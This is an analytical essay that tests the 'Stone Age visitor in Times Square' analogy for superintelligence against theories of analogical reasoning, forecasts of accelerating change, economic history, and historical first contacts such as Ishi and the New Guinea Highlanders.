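# The Stone Age Visitor in Times Square: What Human Technological History Suggests About How Fast a Superior Intelligence Could Change the World

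## The Stone Age visitor in Times Square and the argument drawn from it

Until about twelve thousand years ago, nearly all human beings lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. More than half now live in towns and cities, with electric light, written law and instant communication across oceans. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this history to try to estimate what would follow if machines came to think far better than people. In one common thought experiment, a person from the Stone Age suddenly stands in Times Square in New York and recognises almost nothing. By analogy, a mind well above ours could make the world just as strange to us, perhaps within years.

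The Times Square version has no known inventor. Similar thought experiments with known authors include the blogger Tim Urban's time traveller, who dies of shock on seeing the future, and the visitor from 1914 in an essay by the law professor Tim Wu.

The Stone Age, when people and their ancestors made cutting tools from stone, began around three million years ago and ended at different times in different places as metalworking spread. Most of that period predates our species, but the thought experiment needs one of us, so the visitor is a *Homo sapiens* from a foraging society of, say, twenty thousand years ago. EncycloSearch defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent with intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted human minds. Writers usually add that it must be superior in nearly every kind of thinking, which rules out a chess program. The definition covers only thinking and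 leaves open what the agent can build or move.

### What the visitor sees

Suppose she arrives on a weekday evening. She recognizes some of what she sees at once. People laugh, quarrel and carry children, and somebody is cooking meat at a cart. A mounted police officer rides by, and she knows the horse, though as prey. She knows light after sunset from fire and the moon. She has seen crowds when several bands gathered, but people greeted one another there, and here thousands of strangers walk past without a word.

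Other things have no counterpart in her life. The towers are lit without any fuel that she can see, and the light forms a woman forty metres tall who smiles and then turns into a shoe. She has seen electricity only as lightning. At the cart, a man touches one small flat object to another and walks off with a sausage. She recognises the sausage as food, but she can't see why the vendor gave it to him, because the payment is a change in a bank's records. Cars stop at an empty crossing when a lamp turns red. Her own band has rules and punishes people who break them, but she has never met a rule that strangers wrote down and paid officials enforce.

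Much of what the visitor doesn't understand is out of sight. She could point at a screen and ask about it, but she couldn't do that with the power grid or the traffic code. Anyone explaining a lamp to her would have to start with much more basic ideas.

### Size, incomprehension and speed

Writers put this picture, or the thought behind it, to three uses that are easy to run together.

One claim concerns the size of the gap between us and a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number works better as an expression of alarm than as a measurement, since nobody has a scale on which one mind scores a thousand times another.

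Another claim is that we could not understand the world that a superintelligence made. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 commentary, traces this idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that technology was carrying humanity towards a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge took up the remark in 1993 and argued that our old models of the world would no longer work past such a point. Strictly speaking, both men were talking about prediction, and something unforeseeable can still be understandable once it arrives. Nobody in 1900 predicted the internet, but a patient teacher could have explained it to a telegraph clerk.

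The last claim is about speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that superintelligence would bring challenges far faster than our institutions were designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. In human history, a vast gap opened slowly. Several hundred generations separate the visitor's band from modern Times Square, and hardly any of them woke up in a world they could not recognise. A fast change can also be a small one, or one that everybody understands. The three claims seem to belong together in the thought experiment because the visitor skips all the time in between. The suddenness comes from the time machine, so it is not evidence about the pace of change.

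### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The world of the forager and the world of the modern city differ enormously.
2. Intelligence made the difference.
3. More intelligence than ours would make a comparable difference in far less time.
4. The ideas of such a mind would become physical change without long delay.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence could soon make the world as strange to us as Times Square is to the visitor.

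The scene supports premise 1 well, because it conveys the size of the difference better than a table of statistics would. It doesn't support premise 2, because it shows a beginning and an end but leaves out the causes. Those include farming, writing, trade, coal, a roughly thousandfold growth in population, and a good deal of luck. The visitor and the sausage vendor have much the same kind of brain, so if "intelligence" means what goes on inside one head, the difference between their worlds arose with hardly any difference in intelligence. The premise is more credible if the word covers everything a society has learned and stored, but that is a different claim, and a machine would have to meet different requirements for it to apply.

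Premise 3 has its own arguments, which do not depend on foragers. The best known is Vinge's, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He observes that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which does its testing in the world itself. Humans can run through a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be a similar advance over humans, and Vinge saw no reason why they should not create still more intelligent machines at still shorter intervals. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier used the term "intelligence explosion" for this process, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because machines improve machines.

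Vinge also argues by analogy, but his known case is the step from evolution to human thought. This fits the question better than the visitor does, because the minds changed in that step. It still assumes that a next step exists and is about as large. In an essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind fast superintelligence for which he found no evidence, including the idea that intelligence can expand without limit. Kelly wrote before the current generation of AI systems, and his verdict on the evidence is dated. *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. That figure bears directly on premise 3, but it is weak evidence because code is only one input to AI research, and the share that machines write does not show how much faster the research goes.

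Premise 4 receives the least attention and may be the hardest to establish. Vinge's simulations run inside a computer, and they can replace physical trials only where they are accurate enough. Elsewhere, somebody has to pour the concrete or wait for the patients in a drug trial to recover. Such a step is a bottleneck, a slow stage that limits the whole process however fast the other stages become. There is usually also a diffusion lag, the time between a technology's invention and its wide use. The steel, glass and light that the visitor sees are the kind of thing premise 4 is about, but she cannot tell whether they took a year or a century to put up.

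### Testing the analogy

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and therefore A leads to C. Here, B is the advantage modern people have over foragers, A is the advantage a superintelligence would have over us, and C is a world that the weaker side cannot recognise.

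The argument then depends on which similarities are relevant. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* notes that two things may share many properties and still give no reason to expect that they share a particular further one; the reasoner needs additional premises. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The analogy therefore does not fail simply because a superintelligence would run on silicon.

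Philosophers have worked out more exact tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the main ones. They call the known case the source and the unknown case the target. In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse put source and target in a two-column table, with similarities running across the rows and causes running down each column. Her readers commonly label the entries with three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share.

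Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning in 1749 illustrates these labels. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid but not whether they attracted lightning, so this was a neutral feature. He called for an experiment to find out, but nobody can yet run the corresponding experiment on a superintelligence.

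| Feature | Human history (source) | Superintelligence (target) | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side can do far more than the other | Yes | Yes, by definition | Positive |
| Both sides live under the same laws of nature | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Both sides have much the same kind of brain | Yes | No | Negative |
| The weaker side has writing and science | No | Yes | Negative |
| The weaker side skips the period of change | Yes, in the scene | No | Negative |
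| The gap took thousands of years to open | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |
| New ideas often took decades to spread | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |

A superintelligence would have a different kind of mind from ours, which if anything makes a large gap more likely. But our writing and science make incomprehension less likely, because we could fit new facts into general ideas we already have, such as energy and computation, and the forager has fewer such ideas. We would also live through the change and watch at least its early stages.

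The two neutral rows are awkward for the claim about speed. An argument by analogy assumes that the two cases are alike, and technological change in human history was slow. Anybody who expects a superior intelligence to change the world quickly has to argue that its case will differ from human history in speed, and the Times Square scene gives no reason why it should.

Beyond a completed table, Hesse required that the relations within the source be causal and that no essential property of the source be found missing from the target. Her example of a failure was the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid, which she thought unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry finds her conditions too strict, partly because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

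Paul Bartha's 2010 account begins from that point and has two requirements. The first is a prior association, which is a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the further feature one wants to carry over to the target. The second is a potential for generalisation, which is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

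In the Stone Age visitor analogy, the known similarity is that one side can do far more than the other, and the feature to carry over is the unrecognisable world. Greater individual intelligence can't be what connects the two in human history. It fails Bartha's first test, because Stone Age and modern people have much the same brains. The knowledge that people accumulated and passed on, together with the tools and institutions they built with it, does connect greater ability to the changed world. To carry this connection over, one has to show that a superintelligence would accumulate the same kind of knowledge and put it to use in the world, and do both much faster than people did. The argument can be repaired this way, but it then depends almost entirely on premises 3 and 4.

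### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that writers on AI risk keep offering analogies as if they were arguments, and that readers come away believing they have seen a specific and credible model of AI when no such model exists. He also thinks writers choose their comparisons for effect. One researcher likened training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might maul its keeper as an adult, and Barnett asks why she did not pick a golden retriever. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes a similar problem in policy debates, where people use or attack metaphors so quickly that it becomes unclear how anyone should evaluate them.

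Barnett accepts that analogies can explain a new concept or give someone a mental picture, though neither use proves anything. An analogy can also serve as one case in a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate how often something happens. He considers even this use weak until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the analogy.

The charge of selective choice fits Times Square fairly well, because it is one of the few places on Earth where nearly everything in view is artificial and much of it is there to attract attention. In a forest in Maine in the same year, the same visitor might notice little unusual for some hours apart from the aeroplanes, even though the technological gap would be just as large.

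In a comment on Barnett's post, David Manheim pointed out that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, so nobody can replace the analogies with facts about them. Barnett had called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and Manheim replied that this too relies on a metaphor, moving in a straight line. Another commenter valued analogies because they let two people quickly find where their mental models differ.

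The better reply is narrower, and Barnett partly makes it himself. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison can convey the logical possibility of an AI that turns out otherwise than its makers intended, and denies only that it makes the outcome likely. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry similarly distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": that a hypothesis has a certain probability, or merely that there are sufficient grounds to take it seriously and investigate. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, because they resemble the Earth in circling the sun and turning on an axis. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because we know so little about the properties that matter. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. The Stone Age comparison is suggestive in the same way. Beings with our brains have already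 made a world that other beings with our brains would not recognise, so a second change of that size is a possibility worth investigating, though estimating its probability requires other evidence.

Chris Leong, another of the commenters, suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a rival one and say where between the two the truth lies. A suitable rival to the Stone Age visitor is a baby born this year in a Manhattan hospital. She arrives with much the same brain as the visitor and less knowledge of the world, yet by the age of ten she buys her own lunch at the cart, waits for the traffic light to change and ignores the screens. She crosses as large a gap as the visitor's, but she has ten years to do it and is surrounded by people who already know the city.

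## Shock as a measure of how much the world has changed

The visitor's shock can also measure how much the world has changed. If people at one date would have to skip ten thousand years to be overwhelmed, and people at a later date only two hundred, change seems to have sped up, and readers may be tempted to extrapolate the next interval.

The futurist Alvin Toffler popularized the idea of overwhelming change in his book *Future Shock* (1970). Unlike a time traveller, the people he described were overwhelmed by changes in their own time. They lived in rich industrial countries where, he thought, too much was changing too quickly. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the Wharton business school, describes a cottage industry of futurists who have continued this tradition, including the prominent inventor Ray Kurzweil. Tim Urban takes his theory of progress from Kurzweil, so his time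 traveller also draws indirectly on Toffler.

### Urban's time travellers

Urban (2015) begins *The AI Revolution* with a man from 1750. The essay first appeared on his blog, Wait But Why, and Gizmodo republished it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has recorded it for its series of core readings, so newcomers to the field still encounter the argument in this form.

Urban brings the man to 2015 and shows him a motorway, a concert from fifty years earlier, a live match a thousand miles away, and a phone that films, draws maps and shows a distant friend's face. Urban thinks the shock might kill him, even before he hears about the internet or nuclear weapons.

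The man goes home envious and wants to do the same to somebody else. He travels back about the same number of years, to 1500, and brings a guest to 1750. The guest has to redraw his map of the world and learn some startling physics, but people still travel by horse and sailing ship, and he survives. The man from 1750 has to go back to about 12,000 BC to find someone who would die of the shock, a forager who has never seen a city, a church tower or an ocean-going ship.

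The forager then takes a turn with someone from 24,000 BC, who responds, in Urban's telling, "OK what's your point who cares". The forager therefore has to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone he can introduce to fire and language.

Urban calls the span a person must skip to die of shock a Die Progress Unit. Its length was over 100,000 years for foragers, about 12,000 years once farming began (his own dates make it nearer 14,000), and a couple of hundred years once industry began. By this count, the Stone Age visitor in Times Square crosses two units. Urban explains the shrinking units by what Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that more advanced societies advance faster because they know more and have better tools.

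The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar comparison in "The Discovery of Ignorance", a chapter of his book *Sapiens*. A Spanish peasant falls asleep in the year 1000, wakes as Columbus's crews are boarding their ships, and finds the world familiar. One of those sailors then sleeps for about as long, wakes to the ringtone of an iPhone, and wonders whether he is in heaven or hell. This comparison is cleaner than Urban's because both men skip about five hundred years, so it doesn't require deciding how much shock is fatal. Harari also measures the change directly. By his figures, the world's population has grown 14-fold since 1500, its energy use 115-fold and its production 240-fold.

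Both stories make it believable that change has been faster since 1500 than before. Urban wants his story to show more than that, because he uses it to predict the future.

### From three intervals to a forecast

Urban suggests that the next unit might take only a couple of decades, so the world of 2030 could astonish us as much as the world of 2015 would astonish the man from 1750. He bases this on Kurzweil's estimates of the rate of progress. The three intervals alone are consistent with a wide range of dates.

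Between foraging and farming, the unit shrank from 100,000 years to 12,000, a factor of about 8.3. Between farming and industry, it shrank from 12,000 years to 265 (1750 to 2015), a factor of about 45. Dividing 265 by 8.3 gives a next interval of 32 years, while dividing it by 45 gives 6. One could also use the geometric mean of the two factors, or assume that the factor keeps growing as it did before.

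The starting figure is also uncertain. Urban starts the longest interval with fire and language. Nobody knows when language began, but Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) dates the control of fire to about a million years ago, based on burned bone and plant ash from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. If the starting figure is a million years instead of 100,000, the unit shrank by a factor of 83 between foraging and farming.

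| Rule for the next interval | Factor | Length | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as it did from foraging to farming | 8 | 32 years | 2047 |
| Shrinks by the geometric mean of 8 and 45 | 19 | 14 years | 2029 |
| Shrinks as it did from farming to industry | 45 | 6 years | 2021 |
| Shrinks as it did from foraging to farming, if foragers took a million years | 83 | 3 years | 2018 |
| The factor keeps growing, from 8 to 45 to 246 | 246 | 1 year | 2016 |

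Three of the five dates have passed. A traveller from January 2015 who arrived in 2021 would have wondered about the face masks, but he could have found his way home and cooked dinner. If he arrived today, he would probably survive the shock too. Urban's essay describes a machine that could understand a six-year-old's picture book as a costly research goal. The traveller could now photograph such a book with a phone and discuss the story with it. He would be amazed, but he would still find his kitchen familiar.

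An observer using the same method in 1750 would have had two intervals, 100,000 years and 12,000 years, and one factor, 8. She would have expected the next unit to last about 1,440 years, until around 3190. On Urban's account, it was over by 2015. This is the only case where anyone can check the rule against Urban's own figures, and the rule is wrong by a factor of five. The error is in his favour, since change came sooner than predicted, but a rule that can miss by so much doesn't help in choosing between 2029 and 2047.

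A constant factor also leads to an impossible result. If each unit is 8.3 times shorter than the one before, the units after 2015 last 32 years, then about 4, then about half a year, and so on. Their total never reaches 37 years, so an unlimited number of fatal shocks would have to fit in before 2052. Kurzweil comes close to accepting this, since his "singularity" is a time when progress seems infinitely fast. But some physical limit has to end the pattern before then, and we can't tell from the intervals when it will.

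The intervals are guesses about how imaginary people would feel, although they are treated here as data. A unit of this kind requires finding the shortest fatal jump, which Urban doesn't do. He never considers whether the present would kill a traveller from 1850, or whether the year 1750 would kill a Sumerian from 3000 BC, who knew cities, temples and writing. If the traveller from 1850 would die, the latest interval drops from 265 years to at most 165, and every date in the table changes.

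### Travellers who suggest a slowdown

Other writers have used time travellers and reached a different result. In *The Rise of the Creative Class Revisited*, the urban theorist Richard Florida sends one man from 1900 to the 1950s and another from the 1950s to about 2012, when that edition appeared. The man from 1900 finds cars in place of carriages, aircraft overhead, a house full of electrical appliances, and injections that prevent diseases he knew as fatal. The man from the 1950s drives to work much as before, or takes a train on the same line from the same station. He can watch repeats of his favourite programmes, and he recognises the layout of the computer keyboard. The internet and the pocket telephone are new to him, but he may well ask where the robots he expected are.

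Florida's account up to this point suggests that change has slowed, but he goes on to say that the second man is the more disoriented of the two once the novelty of the technology wears off. Women and people who are not white are managers, his jokes give offence, and he has to smoke in the car park. According to Florida, the man from 1900 would find the society of the 1950s remarkably like his own, so the second man has gone through the deeper change.

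That part of the comparison is shaky. Florida gives his man from 1900 either a factory job or a suit, a tie and a career in one company, but Knowledge at Wharton notes that 35 per cent of Americans lived on farms at the time. The economist Robert Gordon's *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, lists social changes that Florida leaves out. In 1870 more than half of teenage boys worked, and men worked until they became disabled or died. By 1970 Americans had two-day weekends and retirement. Florida is right that technology and social life can change at different times, but he probably puts too much of the social change after 1950.

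Gordon compares the contents of American homes directly, without imagining a traveller. In 1870 people carried water in from outside, heated it over an open hearth and bathed in a tub in the kitchen, some of them once a month. No American household had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940 nearly all urban homes had it, 94 per cent had water and sewer pipes, more than 80 per cent had an indoor flush toilet, 58 per cent had central heating and 56 per cent had a refrigerator. Gordon calls the house of 1870 isolated and the typical house of 1940 "networked", with connections for electricity, gas, telephone, water and sewage.

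The countryside lagged behind, so the figures for all American households are lower. Knowledge at Wharton, citing Gordon's book, reports that 79 per cent had electric light in 1940 and 74 per cent had running water. Both reached almost 100 per cent by 1970, and few such changes to the home remained after that. Gordon counts the microwave oven as the only kitchen appliance since 1970 with a significant effect. Cars serve the same purpose as they did then, though more safely, and air travel has become less comfortable. He grants that entertainment, communication and computing have changed very fast, but Americans spent only about 7 per cent of GDP on them in 2014. What he calls the special century ended in 1970, the year Toffler's book appeared.

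The economist Paul Krugman turned these figures back into a thought experiment in his New York Times review of Gordon's book (2016). Someone today who walked into a city apartment of the 1940s would miss television and the internet, but would find the apartment basically functional and wouldn't be disgusted. City people in 1940 who walked into 1870-style housing were horrified. This version has an advantage over the others because part of it happened. Such housing still stood in the rural South in 1940, and people from the cities could go and see it.

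Something like the experiment happened again in October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy cut power to Manhattan below 34th Street, eight blocks south of Times Square. Gordon describes the storm as pushing many of its victims back to the nineteenth century. They lost the underground trains and the lifts to their apartments, and many had no heat, hot food or running water. Nearly everything they missed most urgently was in place by 1940.

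Gordon limits the special century to the United States. Western Europe and Japan largely caught up in the second half of the twentieth century, and China did so later. A villager from 1970 who woke up in rural China today might see most of Gordon's seventy years of household change, plus the internet, so the most recent half-century would shock her more than any earlier one.

### Decades and eras

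A defender of Urban can reply that Florida and Gordon compare decades while Urban compares eras. Change may be slower in one half-century than in the last, even though it is far faster in each era than in the one before. Gordon does not dispute this, and writes that there was virtually no economic growth for millennia before 1770. A later section covers the measured rates.

Urban gives his own version of this reply, also taken from Kurzweil. Each wave of technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off, and the long acceleration is made up of many such curves in succession. Urban thought that progress had been steep from 1995 to 2007 and flatter from 2008 to 2015, and that another steep phase might be coming. This was a good guess about AI but a weaker defence of the law, because fast decades can't be evidence for acceleration if slow ones never count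 against it.

Urban does not keep to eras either. In the film *Back to the Future* (1985), a teenager goes back thirty years and copes fairly well with 1955. Urban claims that a teenager of 2015 would be much more out of place in 1985, which he describes as a time before personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. (Personal computers and mobile phones were on sale by 1985, though most homes had neither.) His list of novelties is close to Florida's list of exceptions, so the two men largely agree about what changed after the 1950s but disagree about how much it matters. These changes matter a great deal to a teenager, who spends much of the day on entertainment and messages, but less to someone who has just got running water.

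His forecast is also about decades, so we can state his disagreement with Gordon exactly. Suppose that each unit is shorter than the last by a constant factor *r*, and let *T* be the year in which the series runs out. If the change follows a smooth curve, the number of units between two years *a* and *b* is log((*T* − *a*)/(*T* − *b*)) / log *r*. With *r* at 8.3, *T* is 2051. The years from 1940 to 2015 then contain 0.53 of a unit, and the years from 1870 to 1940 contain 0.23. More than half of the change that would kill the man from 1750 should therefore have arrived after 1940. With a factor of 45, the share after 1940 rises to about two thirds.

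Gordon's figures count against Urban's curve for the home, where most of the change came in the seventy years before 1940. The curve fits communication and computing much better. For it to hold for life as a whole, Urban would have to show that the telephone in the visitor's hand matters more than the tap, the toilet and the light switch. People disagree about that, and the Die Progress Unit cannot settle the question because it records only whether the traveller dies.

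### What shock responds to

Shock depends on who is travelling. Urban discussed his unit in a talk at Wharton, and Knowledge at Wharton judged that he meant it tongue-in-cheek, though not entirely. In the talk, the man from 1750 became George Washington, and the man from 1500, who survives his visit to 1750, became Leonardo da Vinci. Leonardo filled notebooks with designs for flying machines and may have been unusually hard to astonish. A ploughman from the same year might have found 1750 more shocking. Florida's second traveller is evidently a white man, since he is shocked to find people of other races in charge, whereas a black woman from Alabama in 1955 might first notice that she could sit anywhere on the bus.

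Harari's peasant is also less typical than he seems. If he came from near Córdoba, he would have fallen asleep under a caliph and woken under a Catholic queen, and the great mosque would have become a cathedral. He would recognise the plough and the mules but might not understand his neighbours' speech or prayers. Harari allows for changes in manners and borders and still thinks the man would feel at home. That is reasonable only if tools matter more than religion and language.

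People are less shocked by new things once they have had time to get used to them. Our World in Data points out that 66 years separate the Wright brothers' flight of 1903 from the Moon landing, and that many people lived to see both. They had time to get used to aeroplanes in between. Gordon remarks that we are so used to our comforts that we forget how recent they are. Some real people have also met industrial society with very little warning. One of them, Ishi, left a foraging life in California in 1911 and lived long enough for others to record his reactions. A traveller's shock in the first hour therefore reflects how abruptly the new things appeared as well as how different they are.

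Shock also favours visible changes. The giant woman in Times Square who turns into a shoe would stop almost any traveller in the street, though she has very little effect on how anyone lives. The fall in infant mortality affected people's lives much more but is harder to see. Knowledge at Wharton, citing Gordon's book, reports that 215 of every 1,000 American babies died in infancy in 1880, a rate that had held for hundreds of years. By 1950 the figure was 27. Gordon calls this decline one of the most important single facts in American economic history. GDP leaves it out. When the economist William Nordhaus added the value of better health, his growth rate for the first half of the twentieth century was about double the conventional one.

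A man who travelled from 1880 to 1950 would be shocked by the cars, but he would have to stay with a family for some years or read the dates in a graveyard to notice that more children were surviving. Much of the cause was also hidden, in the water and sewer pipes under the street.

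## What happened when people with stone tools met societies with metal and machines

Real people have made journeys much like the Stone Age visitor's, but none of them came from the Stone Age. Ishi, who walked out of the hills of northern California in 1911, was a small child during the American Civil War. The New Guinea Highlanders who met Australian gold prospectors in the 1930s were farmers whose people had farmed for more than nine thousand years, according to World Rainforest Movement's *First contact in Papua New Guinea a clash of world views*. That is about three thousand years longer than anyone has farmed in Britain. Within the last few centuries, the Highlanders had adopted the sweet potato, a South American plant, as their main crop.

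These people had histories as long as anyone else's, and in most cases their neighbours' goods or diseases had reached them before any stranger did. In a footnote to *The World Until Yesterday*, reproduced in WTTW's *Excerpt*, the geographer Jared Diamond writes that contact has at least partly changed every surviving traditional society. Like the visitor, these people worked mainly with stone tools and then had to deal, at short notice, with people who had steel or machines.

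### Ishi in San Francisco

Ishi belonged to the Yahi, a band of the Yana people who lived near Mount Lassen. Settlers hunted them for about twenty years after the Gold Rush. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz writes that California's native population was originally perhaps 300,000 and fell by 94 per cent in a generation. A handful of Yahi survived and hid in the canyon of Deer Creek for about forty years.

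*Hunting With Ishi* (1974), a reprint of chapters from 1923, is the fullest first-hand account of what followed. Its author, Saxton Pope, was a surgeon who became Ishi's doctor and hunting companion. According to Pope, a surveying party for a power company found the last camp in 1908 and took the bows, the fishing tackle and a fur robe. Ishi's mother and uncle died soon afterwards. In August 1911 Ishi turned up alone and half starved on the edge of Oroville, where a butcher's boy found him in a corral and the constable jailed him. He refused food and water because he expected the white men to kill him. Thomas Waterman, an anthropologist from the University of California, tried one Indian language after another until he tapped the frame of the cot and said *siwini*, the Yana word for pine wood, and Ishi's face lit up. Waterman and his colleague Alfred Kroeber gave Ishi a home in the university's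 museum in San Francisco.

Kroeber thought arriving in the city was, for Ishi, as if Kroeber himself "were to visit the moon". The Anderson Valley Advertiser's *When Native Met City Lights* relates that five days later Kroeber drove Ishi to the ocean, expecting the surf to interest him more than anything people had built. It was a warm Sunday, and Ishi looked down from the bluff at thousands of San Franciscans on the beach and said "hansi saltu", many white people, over and over. He had spent most of his life with a few companions, and white people had killed most of his relatives, so his reaction may have had little to do with technology.

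Matches and mechanical window shades impressed Ishi more than aeroplanes did, according to Burning Shore's *Ishi's Cave*. FoundSF's *Ishi* reports that when somebody showed him an aeroplane, he asked only whether there was a white man up there. He spent the summer of 1915 with the Waterman family in Berkeley, where he watched the trolley cars for hours and, according to the Berkeley Historical Plaque Project's *Ishi, Yahi Indian*, believed that a "supernatural power" drove them.

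Urban's time traveller reacts most strongly to whatever is most advanced, whereas Ishi seems to have reacted most to things he could compare with something he did himself. Pope reports that Ishi could make fire with two sticks of buckeye in less than two minutes, so he knew how much work a match saved. He had no similar way to judge an aeroplane, and he already knew flight from watching birds.

Ishi learned city life quickly. Pope found that he soon handled the knife, file, saw, vice, hammer and axe like an expert. The museum employed him as a janitor, partly to teach him the value of money. According to the online biography *Ishi – Last of the Yahi*, he learned about 600 words of English and became financially independent. Within two months of his arrival he had been to a vaudeville show. He rode the trolleys and ferries and played jacks with the neighbourhood children. He was selective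 about what he adopted. According to ICT's *Native history Ishi emerges from mountains and enters the white world*, he kept his hair long and used traditional medicines where he thought they worked better than Western ones. He finished his bows with shellac, which was new to him, but he wouldn't make baskets for the museum because that was women's work.

In 1914 the anthropologists took Ishi back to Deer Creek for a visit. He showed them the old camps and deer licks but did not want to stay. According to Pope, he enjoyed living as white people did, and he believed that the spirits of his dead filled the old country. The second reason makes him a doubtful example of how attractive modern life is, because his whole community was dead and he could not return to the life he had shared with them.

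All this evidence comes through other people. *Tony Platt on Ishi*, a review of a later book on the case, quotes Ishi as saying, "I will not tell anything about myself." Even his name is a substitute, since "ishi" is the Yahi word for a man. The witnesses also stood to benefit if he was untouched. Hoodline (2016) reports that Kroeber told the press Ishi was the "most uncontaminated aborigine" in the world. Pope wrote that Ishi had no name for iron, cloth, horse or road, which is hard to reconcile with Pope's own story that ranchers near Deer Creek found arrowheads in their sheep. Ishi had lived for decades within reach of settlers and knew what a gun did, so he was better prepared for San Francisco than the Stone Age visitor would be for Times Square.

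Ishi had no preparation for the city's diseases. Pope treated him for one infection after another, although he ate well and slept outdoors, and in March 1916 he died of tuberculosis. A lack of inherited resistance, which Pope blamed, can't be the whole explanation, because the disease was common in the city and had killed Kroeber's young wife not long before. Kroeber wrote from New York to forbid an autopsy, which Yahi beliefs about the dead ruled out, and said that if anyone mentioned the interests of science, "science can go to hell". Pope performed one anyway. Kroeber then sent the brain to the Smithsonian Institution, which kept it until 2000, when a group in northern California with Yana ancestry buried it. "The last of the Yahi" was an exaggeration, as that group's existence shows, and ICT notes that descendants of Ishi's people are alive today.

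### First contact in the New Guinea Highlands

When Ishi died, about a million people in the mountains of New Guinea had still never seen a European. Colonial governments ran the coast and thought the interior was almost empty. In 1930, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, two Australians looking for gold, crossed the island on foot and found valleys full of gardens and villages. Willis reconstructed their journey in *An Epic Journey* (1969). Leahy led larger expeditions in 1933 and took a film camera.

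Fifty years later the filmmakers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson showed Leahy's footage to people who were in it. Their documentary, the subject of Australian Screen's *First Contact*, combines the footage with interviews with the two surviving Leahy brothers and Highlanders who had watched them arrive. This is unusually good evidence for a first contact, though the Highlanders were remembering events from their childhood or youth.

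The Highlanders' known world had been very small. Goods from the coast reached them through many hands, but people from the coast did not. Gerigl Gande, a Highlander, said in the 1980s that his people couldn't get past their enemies, the Naugla, and thought nobody existed beyond them. Another man, quoted in Discovering Something New Every Day (2015) from Diamond's book, remembered crying with terror while his father pulled him into the tall grass to hide. After the strangers left, the adults tried to work out what they were. They believed that the skin of the dead turned white, so they decided that the strangers were their own dead relatives come back, and that nobody should kill them.

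This was a reasonable inference from a false theory, and people tested it. The Los Angeles Times' *Voices of Ancestors Sing Across Time* describes a Highlander rubbing a white man's leg to see whether the colour was paint. Connolly and Anderson recorded that a man hid and watched where one of the strangers went to relieve himself. Others then inspected the spot and concluded that the skin might be different but the smell was the same as their own. The Highlanders did not know where Australia was or how a rifle worked, but they found out fairly soon that the strangers were men.

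The Australians misread the encounter too. *About Yali* (Savage Minds, 2005) draws on the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's work to explain how. The prospectors assumed that their equipment was what impressed the Highlanders. Around Mount Hagen, on Strathern's account, it mattered at least as much that they had pearl shells, which Highlanders prized and gave each other at weddings and in settling disputes. Having shells made the prospectors people the Highlanders could deal with. Leahy's men flew in shells and used them to buy food and labour. They also killed a number of people with rifles.

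### From 1930 to independence

A Highland girl who was ten when Leahy and Dwyer came through was fifty-five when Papua New Guinea became independent of Australia in September 1975. She had seen steel axes replace stone ones. The change was quick where steel axes arrived early, because a steel axe fells a tree several times faster and people could use one without being taught, but it took decades to reach everyone. Diamond, who first came in 1964, had friends who told him they had made their last stone axes and fought in their last traditional battles only ten years before he met them.

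Government spread through the Highlands more slowly than steel axes did. Australian patrols opened the main valleys in the 1930s, but the war interrupted them, and some districts got their first government post only around 1950. By 1964 Highlanders were voting for a national assembly and growing coffee as a cash crop, and a road connected them to the coast. Schooling spread the most slowly. The territory had a university in Port Moresby by the late 1960s, but most Highlanders of the girl's age never learned to read.

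Some ideas changed less than the goods did. Joe Leahy, the son of Michael Leahy and a Highland woman, twice bought land from leaders of the Ganiga people to plant coffee. According to Neatorama's *The Reckoning* (2018), the Ganiga had never thought of land as something people could buy or sell, and they agreed because Joe Leahy promised that those who worked on the plantation would become rich, which they did not. Everyone involved could grow coffee and count money within a few years, but half a century after first contact they still disagreed about what it meant to sell land.

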